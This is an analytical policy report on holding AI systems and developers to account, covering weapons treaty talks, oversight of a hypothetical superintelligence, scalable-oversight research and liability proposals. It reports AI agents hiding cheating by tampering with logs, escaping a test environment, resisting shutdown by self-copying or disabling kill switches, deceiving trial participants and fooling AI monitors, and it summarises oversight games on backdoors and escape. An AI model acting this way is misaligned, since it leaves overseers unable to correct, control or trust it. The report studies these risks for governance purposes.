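Unlike a lawsuit, a treaty could ban some weapons before they cause harm. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

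Support for a binding treaty was broad. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had backed a call for negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start them, and about 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to stop the plan.

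The parties agreed instead that a group of government experts will develop an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or only a set of guidelines. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity, according to A News. Both descriptions seem right, because the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, but the states that refused a treaty this year can refuse one again in 2028.

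Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing law is enough. They say the laws of war already cover every weapon, including future ones, so a commander who sends out a machine that can't meet the usual duties to protect civilians is already breaking the law. A ban would also need a definition of autonomy, which engineers could soon make obsolete. And it might block weapons that would spare civilians, as the US suggested to the same forum in 2018. The airstrike on Minab gives some support to the claim that existing law is enough, because the duty to verify the target was clear but nobody was able to enforce it.

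The ICRC replies that the problem lies in applying those duties. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where, as A News explains. She can't weigh the harm to civilians around a target she doesn't know about. Existing law requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify how unpredictable a weapon may be before using it is itself a failure of precaution. A treaty could settle that by limiting how long such a weapon operates, over what area and against which targets. The ICRC also wants an outright ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people. The convention's history supports this reply, because in 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers by name even though general law already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

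The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, since a treaty has little effect on a country that stays out of it. Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. That is how 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The consensus rule exists to avoid a treaty that the key countries don't join. But it also lets the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons block any special rules on them, even if the countries more likely to be attacked with those weapons ask for such rules.

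Even a strong treaty would probably not have covered the strikes described here. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition used in the talks requires one system both to select a target and to attack it. At Barisha, Maven detected the vehicle and a commander ordered the attack. If the treaty keeps that definition, an army can avoid the treaty's rules by having a person approve each strike, however little that person knows.

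### Race, power and what the evidence can show

Four separate obstacles kept these people from getting an answer, and race may matter to each in a different way:

| Obstacle | Who could remove it | Evidence about race |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about strikes | The Pentagon, or Congress by law | Journalists infer a racial motive |
| Immunity of states | Congress, for claims in American courts | The rules are neutral on paper; some scholars trace them to colonial rule |
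| Jurisdiction over foreign companies | Kenya's courts | The claimants allege discrimination; no court has ruled on it |
| Consensus in the weapons talks | The parties, or a majority in another forum | None; military interests explain the votes |

Ethnicity clearly mattered in one event. Facebook users singled out Meareg Amare as a Tigrayan and called him a danger to another ethnic group, the Amhara. But what these users wrote doesn't show why Meta left the posts up.

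The argument that race played a part in Somalia rests mostly on inference. Trump has repeatedly insulted Somalis. In an article translated by Britské listy as *Zabiti při cestě ze školy domů* (2026), the Guardian asked whether his contempt led senior officials to believe they could kill civilians without consequences. This is plausible, but nobody has produced an order or a witness connecting his remarks to a particular strike.

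A drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 said that his colleagues in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks before a strike, but that in Africa the checks "were lessened", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. He said this was because "no one was paying attention". Contempt for Africans in particular could have produced the same difference, as could the much smaller number of reporters and American troops in Somalia, and his testimony isn't enough to establish which did.

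Some scholars look for the influence of race in the origins of international law. The legal historian Antony Anghie argues that European jurists developed the modern idea of sovereignty partly to justify ruling peoples they considered uncivilised, and that international law still reflects this. If he is right, a rule can work against former colonies without anyone today intending it. But his argument is about the origins of the rules and doesn't explain why a given claim failed. Immunity would have stopped an Italian family from suing Germany, just as it would stop a Syrian family from suing the US.

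Race explains very little about the positions countries took in the Geneva talks. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand stood with Brazil, Mexico and Panama, while the US and Russia, which agree on little else about security, were on the same side. The opponents all have advanced arms industries, and each has recently fought a war or is fighting one now.

The Kenyan case is the most likely to produce evidence. The claimants say that Meta protected users in other countries better than it protected Africans, and that this discriminated by race and by ethnic and social origin. Meta could have a commercial explanation, such as spending more on moderation where advertising earns more. Its records could test that explanation, which would look weak if Meta spent less per user on moderating Amharic than on moderating a European language that brought in similar revenue. Meareg needs Meta's data,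 just as the Dutch parents needed the tax office's data before anyone could measure discrimination against them. Only a court with jurisdiction can order Meta to hand it over.

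## A future superintelligence: which checks would still work

If a Kenyan court obtains Meta's records, engineers and economists can read them and explain them to the judges. That might be impossible with the records of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks.

In a hypothetical case, a government lets a superintelligence run its economic policy, including interest rates, taxes and spending. For two years the economy grows quickly. In the third year the system lets the largest bank in a shipbuilding region fail, and 40,000 people lose their jobs. It tells parliament that a rescue would have caused a much worse crisis five years later. A parliamentary committee opens an inquiry.

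### The committee's four problems

The committee needs an explanation that it can follow. A two-page summary in plain English would be easy to read, but the members couldn't tell whether it gave the real reasons or merely persuasive ones. Part of this problem already exists. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, which they could not fully understand. Senators also heard that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

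To judge the explanation, the committee must compare what happened with what would have happened if the government had rescued the bank. Economists make the same kind of comparison when they judge a central bank, but their models are about as good as the central bank's. Their models would be far worse than the system's, so if theirs showed that a rescue would have worked, the system could reply, perhaps truthfully, that they had overlooked something.

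Imposing a consequence is harder still. A finance minister who ruins a region can lose her job, but the system has no career, so the committee could only recommend narrowing its powers, retraining it or switching it off. These measures work only if the system can't avoid them. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that AI models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that people have already caught models trying all three. A superintelligence might do these things without being caught.

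The last step is to reverse the decision. Parliament could pay to reopen the bank, and some of the shipyards might rehire. Taking back all economic policy requires people who can run it, and after ten years the finance ministry may have none. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) describes an American bill that would let officials order a shutdown when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill might not cover this case, since the developer built the system to make this sort of decision. If officials did shut it down, they would need people to take over setting interest rates by the next morning.

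### Why separate checks could fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. He calls this similarity cognitive comparability. Nobody had to state the assumption, because it had always held. He tests it on a system much like the one above, except that its authority covers a limited area, humans can override it, and people must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on malice.

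Rost evaluates the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he first applies to a human institution:

| Dimension | What it requires | Human comparison | Problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | A secret risk score for criminal sentencing | Nobody may be able to follow the reasons |
| Accountability | The institution is open, answers to a forum and can face sanctions | Independent central banks | The forum cannot evaluate the answers |
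| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | It may be able to resist |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power, even if it is kind | The European Commission | They depend on its restraint |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | It does almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing |
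| Institutional resilience | Its failures stay contained | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

Rost calls the asymmetry between overseers and an institution bounded when the overseers know less but can still evaluate the institution for themselves, and radical when they no longer can. The asymmetry between legislators and central bankers is bounded. Legislators know less about monetary policy, but they have staff economists, can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the governor.

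Under bounded asymmetry, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may publish uninformative minutes and still have to answer a committee's questions. If three independent checks each miss one bad decision in ten, all three together will miss only one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same staff economists, who are wrong about one bad decision in ten, they will together miss one in ten. Rost argues that under radical asymmetry, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together in a similar way, because people can't assess, question or contest a decision that they can't evaluate. The other three dimensions have separate problems, some of which he thinks better institutions could solve.

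The reviews before the Minab strike also failed together, but someone looking at a satellite image could have corrected the database entry they relied on. Rost worries about a case where no such image exists or nobody can read it.

Rost's argument is partly true by definition, because he calls an asymmetry "radical" once it starts to disable the checks. Whether a real superintelligence would be past that point remains open. Rost admits that much depends on the distinction between opacity, where we lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, and incomprehensibility, where we could see all of it and still not follow it. Better tools might fix opacity. Rost expects incomprehensibility, because he thinks a system limited to reasoning people can follow would lose most of its advantage. This is less obvious than he suggests, since many mathematical proofs are very hard to find but fairly easy to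 check, and the same may be true of some good economic policies.

### Experts we already judge

Patients choose surgeons without knowing how to operate, and judges rule on DNA evidence they couldn't analyse themselves. If we can hold surgeons and DNA analysts to account without sharing their expertise, perhaps we could do the same with a superintelligence.

One of Rost's own examples supports this objection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, with warnings about its limits. The company behind it kept the method secret, but researchers could still test the predictions against what offenders later did, and they found that untrained volunteers predicted just as well.

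People can judge experts in this way when three conditions hold. Other experts of similar ability can check the work, as when a second surgeon reviews an operation. There are many similar cases with visible results. And the expert has little power to change the results we judge her by.

The committee has none of these advantages. Only another superintelligence could give a second opinion of equal quality, and it might share the first one's training and mistakes. A country rarely decides whether to let its largest regional bank fail, so there is no long record of comparable decisions. The system also influences the figures parliament would judge it by. If its target is low unemployment, it could move the shipbuilders into training courses that don't lead to jobs. Human ministers have tried similar tricks, but their opponents could usually work out what they were doing.

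*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a way for a person to accept an AI system's answer without understanding how the system got it. She relies only on checks the answer has passed, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If that limit is one in four, a false claim will pass five checks at most once in 1,024 times. The limit has to hold even when the system's earlier answers affect what she asks next. This could work well for a claim about last month's tax receipts, but it's hard to think of such a check for the claim that rescuing a bank would have caused a crisis in five years.

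The comparison with surgeons therefore justifies letting a superintelligence do some jobs, such as designing a drug that doctors then test on patients, but not letting it run an economy. Rost similarly suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

### Can a weaker system supervise a stronger one?

The government could instead use a weaker, trusted AI system to monitor the superintelligence. Researchers call this scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent, and estimated how often the guard would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on a public scale. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times out of 11.

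| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of several villagers, identify the player who is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is on the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

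Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These figures come from curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, and they already include the benefit of working in stages where that helps. In this approach, a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages had a 90% chance, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time. The risk also returns with each new system. If a government installed a stronger system every year, with a 10% chance each time of losing control for good, it would more likely than not lose control within seven years.

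The games are crude, and their success rates are weak evidence about a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and the escape game only involved a chatbot talking its way out of a fictional company. The more useful result is that task design affects who benefits from greater ability. In Debate, greater ability helped judges but gave debaters almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than guards, but mainly because the attackers' altered programs worked more often, not because they hid the flaws better.

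*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested another design in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. The gain for weak judges is encouraging because a committee overseeing a superintelligence would be a very weak judge. However, a judge who relies on the two advisers reaching agreement can be misled if they have agreed to deceive her, a danger that Engels and colleagues also raise for debate.

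*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such methods in production, and no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output.

Krishnan reports that METR's Chris Painter told the Senate hearing in September that, in the meantime, the companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how this can go wrong. According to Semafor, one AI analyst failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three human investigators, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation"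 because it relied so heavily on AI.

A person who knew what the board was could see the mistake at once, so this is still bounded asymmetry. But the gap may be widening. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude sped up the code for training a small model by a factor of three in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. He also warns that the tools for detecting deceptive AI are getting worse.

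### Who would answer for the bank?

The developer would find it hard to claim that it had never imagined a disaster. In 2023, many leaders of the field, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10% to 20% chance of losing control. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley quoted three Anthropic researchers in a letter to OpenAI who had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

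Given these warnings, the developer can't claim complete ignorance, but they don't prove that it foresaw this particular harm. Someone who fears extinction may never have thought about a bank in a shipbuilding region. It matters more whether the developer knew that nobody would be able to check the system's decisions. If it knew this and still sold the system for economic policy, it would be in much the same position as Sparrow's air force if it launched the bomber knowing that nobody had tested whether the bomber could recognise surrender.

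A warning can also shift responsibility to the people who receive it. If the developer told the government plainly that no one could verify the system's decisions, the ministers took that risk knowingly. The shipbuilders did not, nor did people in neighbouring countries whose exports depended on the yards. And if every warning were treated as a confession, companies would learn to keep quiet.

With ignorance ruled out, the developer would probably say that a less careful company would have built the system anyway. This is an attempt to justify the risk, and it may be true. But if five companies all say it, each can be right about the other four while together they create the danger they all predicted. The natural answer is to call for joint restraint. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon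 Musk have all called for a coordinated slowdown. Such a call counts in a developer's favour if the developer then accepts limits that put it at some disadvantage, but counts for much less if it continues at full speed while waiting for the others.

States have also been warned. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes plans for Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts to brief American senators from both parties in September 2026. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law to ban the development of superintelligence. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early in the year. A government that permits the technology can point out that experts disagree, since the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk of losing control negligible. That disagreement would be a good reason for delaying restrictions if mistakes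 were easy to undo, but a mistake with superintelligence might not be.

Some senators also fear losing the race with China. At the September hearing, Ruben Gallego objected that a government that severely restricts the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. If he is right, American lawmakers are giving up safeguards because of a rival that might have accepted some safeguards too.

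In the bank case, the ministers who handed over economic policy are the clearest candidates for blame. They knew, or should have known, that they wouldn't be able to judge the system's decisions, and they could still have refused at the handover. Two years later, their control may be mostly formal. Voters can remove them, but the next government will inherit the same system and may not dare to switch it off.

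The superintelligence might be more blameworthy than any AI system before it. It could understand the shipbuilders' losses better than the committee does. If it could also suffer, much of Sparrow's objection to punishing machines would no longer apply. It could then deserve blame even if nobody had the power to hold it to account.

### Does this distract from the harms of today?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the attention superintelligence receives. They take long-term risks seriously, but they think the debate treats a speculative technology as inevitable. In their view, people therefore ask how to make a superintelligence safe when they should first ask whether to build it at all.

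They also object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the result outweighs any injustice people suffer now. The probabilities are personal judgements, not frequencies like those of coin tosses. The focus on extinction also suits AI companies, which can look responsible by funding research on a distant danger while they avoid answering for discrimination, manipulation or their data centres' energy use.

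Superintelligence is not inevitable, which makes developers and states more responsible for building or permitting it. Blaming them would be unfair if nobody could have stopped it, so a company that calls superintelligence inevitable is also giving itself an excuse.

The criticism of the numbers applies to some of the evidence above. Amodei's 10% to 20% is a guess, and so is 2047, the median date for human-level AI in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Rost cites with caution. But the argument about failing checks doesn't need a probability of extinction or a count of future people. A case in which forty thousand jobs are lost and a committee can't tell whether the losses were necessary is enough to support it.

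The charge that the subject puts no burden on companies was more convincing in September 2025 than it is now. Since then, OpenAI's loss of control over its agents has led to lawsuits and investigations, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would forbid part of what the leading companies are trying to build. Loi and colleagues may still be right that the subject takes money and attention from other problems. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to people harmed by benefits or hiring software. A foundation worried about extinction might well have spent it on preventing pandemics.

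Rost replies that these "are not future problems", because checks can start to fail together wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system. The Dutch benefits model was simple enough for any competent statistician to understand, yet neither the civil servants nor, for years, the courts protected the parents.

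## Proposals for holding someone to account before a superintelligence exists

If a superintelligence could escape the checks on it, people need to hold its developer to account before anyone switches it on. Negligence and product liability law mostly make someone pay after the harm is done. The prospect of paying can make a company careful, but it has much less effect when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

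### What the company stands to lose

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in a given year, *H* the harm it would do and *A* the company's assets. The expected harm is *p* × *H* a year. A court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's expected payment is only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*.

Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world economy produces in a year:

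- Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $100 trillion = $100 billion a year.
- Expected payment: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

A precaution that removed the risk for $60 billion a year would be well worth it for society, but a company that looked only at damages would spend no more than $1 billion on it. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so they do not fully deter it. Strict liability would make the victims' case easier to win, but it would not increase the amount the company was willing to spend. Prison sentences, such as those in the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, do not depend on a company's assets, but they require courts that still function after the disaster.

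Managers at AI labs already have a reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it could kill them too. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts this in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), but says fear for their own lives won't make them as careful as the risk of eight billion deaths warrants.

### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they could not cover. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the accident suggests that something far worse could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

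In the invented example, $99 billion of the expected harm goes unpaid each year. If the yearly chance of a related accident is 50%, the company must pay $99 billion ÷ 0.5 = $198 billion for each one, which it can afford. If the chance is only 5%, it must pay $1.98 trillion for each one, almost twice what it has. It would go bankrupt, and its expected payment for such accidents would be about $50 billion a year, roughly half of what the scheme needs. With these figures, the scheme starts to fail when the yearly chance of a related accident drops below about 10%.

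In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors, and 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

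He gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S* is the plaintiff's punitive award and *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is all the payable harm the company should expect to cause. The last fraction compares how closely this type of accident is tied to the catastrophe (*E*<sub>P</sub>) with the average for all payable accidents (*E*<sub>A</sub>). If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2.

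Weil defines *C*<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests that a court could estimate it from the harm the system actually did. In the invented example with a 50% chance of an accident, a court using this estimate would award $99 billion in a year with an accident and nothing in other years, so the company would expect to pay only half of what it should.

The hardest number to prove is *N*. One expert might put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, and the award for the same accident would then be $198 billion or $198 million. Weil answers that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also thinks inaccurate awards are acceptable as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. That seems too optimistic when awards come close to the company's assets. The company can't pay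 more than it has, which limits the effect of awards that are too high but does nothing to correct those that are too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

American law presents further obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, though Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could change this. They have less control over the constitutional limits on the size of these awards. The law firm Goodwin (2007) quotes the Supreme Court's view that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages will be valid, and that the limit may be nearer one to one when compensation is high. Weil's clinical trial has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the participants would share $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

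The U.S. Supreme Court also held in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The possible victims of a catastrophe are outside the case and have not been harmed. A supporter could reply that the award punishes the company for taking the risk. But Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent bases punitive damages on a risk that never came about.

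The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of accident he has in mind, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and could have attacked something more dangerous than a library of AI models. The prospect of billions in damages might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue. It might also have led the two companies to settle privately for much less, in which case OpenAI would not have paid for most of the risk it created.

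A reader of Weil's summary worried that companies would work on preventing only the small accidents. Weil's formula tries to discourage this by tying damages to the catastrophic risk, but he accepts that the scheme works badly if developers expect few near misses. It is therefore weakest against the system that worries people most, a superintelligence that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because such a system would produce very few near misses.

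Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would make companies more careful, since they might consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than improving safety. He proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its risk. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk. To reward honesty, the survey would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Because developers have a reason to understate the risk, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

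The fee doesn't depend on a near miss, a plaintiff or a jury. In the invented example, the fee would be about $100 billion a year. The company probably couldn't afford that for long, so it would have to make the system safer or wait, which may be the right result. The survey could still be badly wrong, because there is no record of past superintelligences to check it against.

### The nuclear model and the losses above the cap

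Weil and Trout both see a role for insurance. Weil would require more coverage as a system's dangerous abilities grew. A developer could release the system only if it found an affordable policy or investors willing to put up enough money instead. This would give a cautious outsider a say in the decision, but insurers limit how much they cover. Weil told AXRP that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

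The American nuclear industry already has compulsory insurance for disasters. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it pays the public after an accident:

1. The owners of each nuclear site must buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess. Each reactor owes up to about $158 million, plus a possible 5% surcharge.
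3. The total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability for the accident ends there.
4. Congress decides whether anyone pays for losses above the cap. The act does not say where the money would come from.

This arrangement has worked well for smaller accidents. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

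But no American accident has ever exhausted even the first layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The act would cap liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. The victims would bear the other $42 billion or more unless Congress made taxpayers pay it. They might also have to wait for compensation, because the act limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

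A cap can also weaken deterrence. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes strict but capped liability for AI developers and argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. This is a good defence of a cap close to the value of those assets. A $16.3 billion cap would reduce the expected payment in the invented example from $1 billion a year to about $16 million. Weil objects that the nuclear model makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He says regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for AI systems of any ability.

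The shared second layer deserves more attention than the cap. If every developer had to contribute after another's accident, each would have a reason to watch its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that covers only catastrophic risks. He would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owns. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

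A pool also works best when its members are unlikely to fail together. Experts at the Washington panel that Keith covered warned that different companies' AI systems may share the same weaknesses. Half a dozen developers in a pool could then all need money at once. Insurance could therefore help with a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, but not with one that threatens civilisation. Trout points out that governments could not pay the damages from that either.

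### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. For a catastrophe, it concludes, only licensing and testing in advance will do. The existing proposals for advance checks differ a good deal in what happens when a company fails one:

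| Check | Who can refuse it | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded in a company by agreement | The company | The company, and anyone else it agrees to tell | Whatever the company decides |
| Audit under a state law | No developer the law covers | Whoever the law names | Whatever penalty the law sets |
| White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's own board | The committee sees that the company fixes the fault |
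| Anthropic's draft federal bill | No developer the bill covers | The Commerce Department, if the risk is imminent | A federal judge may suspend the model |

In September 2026 the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things a visitor would miss. METR's investigators, for example, had only six days at OpenAI after the July breach. An evaluator there since May might have connected the agents' message board with the break-in at the end of June. But the company can end the arrangement, so an evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to soften criticism.

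A state law such as Illinois's SB 315 can make audits mandatory, which gives the public somebody to complain to if an audit never happens. But a mandatory audit that ends in a confidential report and a small fine may change less than a voluntary one that the company publishes. State laws may also not last. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on outside audits, risk disclosures and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

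President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Under the four layers quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and provides for no government-appointed auditor. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Axios, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms.

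The accord covers training as well as release, which matters because the July breach happened during testing. A board committee can also question managers and, in principle, help to remove them. But its members are company directors, so although they may be independent of the managers, they still answer to a company that loses money when it delays a model. If they accept a weak explanation, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to demand a better one.

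Still, a voluntary promise can have legal effects. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told the panel in Washington that the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies using AI. If a company falsely told customers that it followed the accord, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive. California takes a similar approach in its unfair competition claim against OpenAI. A company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

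Anthropic's draft bill has stronger enforcement. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess each developer. The developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and be likely to cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.

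The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so it could have been over before the evaluators' deadline. The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem, because a developer could argue that a 1 in 1,000 risk this year is not imminent, even though that risk is worth $100 billion in the invented example. The bill seems better suited to stopping a model that is about to do something terrible than to stopping a company from building one that nobody can control.

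Anthropic also has an interest in limiting who can stop its models. In June, Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes the suspension to export controls. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would apparently have to convince a judge before stopping a model. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the judge would need expert help to understand the evidence. The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House, would let the government itself halt a dangerous model. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft.

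### Making the AI system a legal person

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests making an AI agent a legal person if it has outlived its owner, so that victims have someone to sue. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could have the duty to pay damages without the right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

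The article's model comes from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, reject the idea that suing a ship makes it a person. The procedure gives a court power over property when the owner is absent or unknown. When the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, nobody thought the casks had acquired legal duties. If this view is right, suing ships is a good precedent for seizing an AI agent's assets but a poor one for making the agent a legal person, since a court can seize the assets without granting personhood.

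The comparison with ships also fails because an AI system, unlike a ship, might be in several countries at once. Arresting one copy of a superintelligence would do little to the others.

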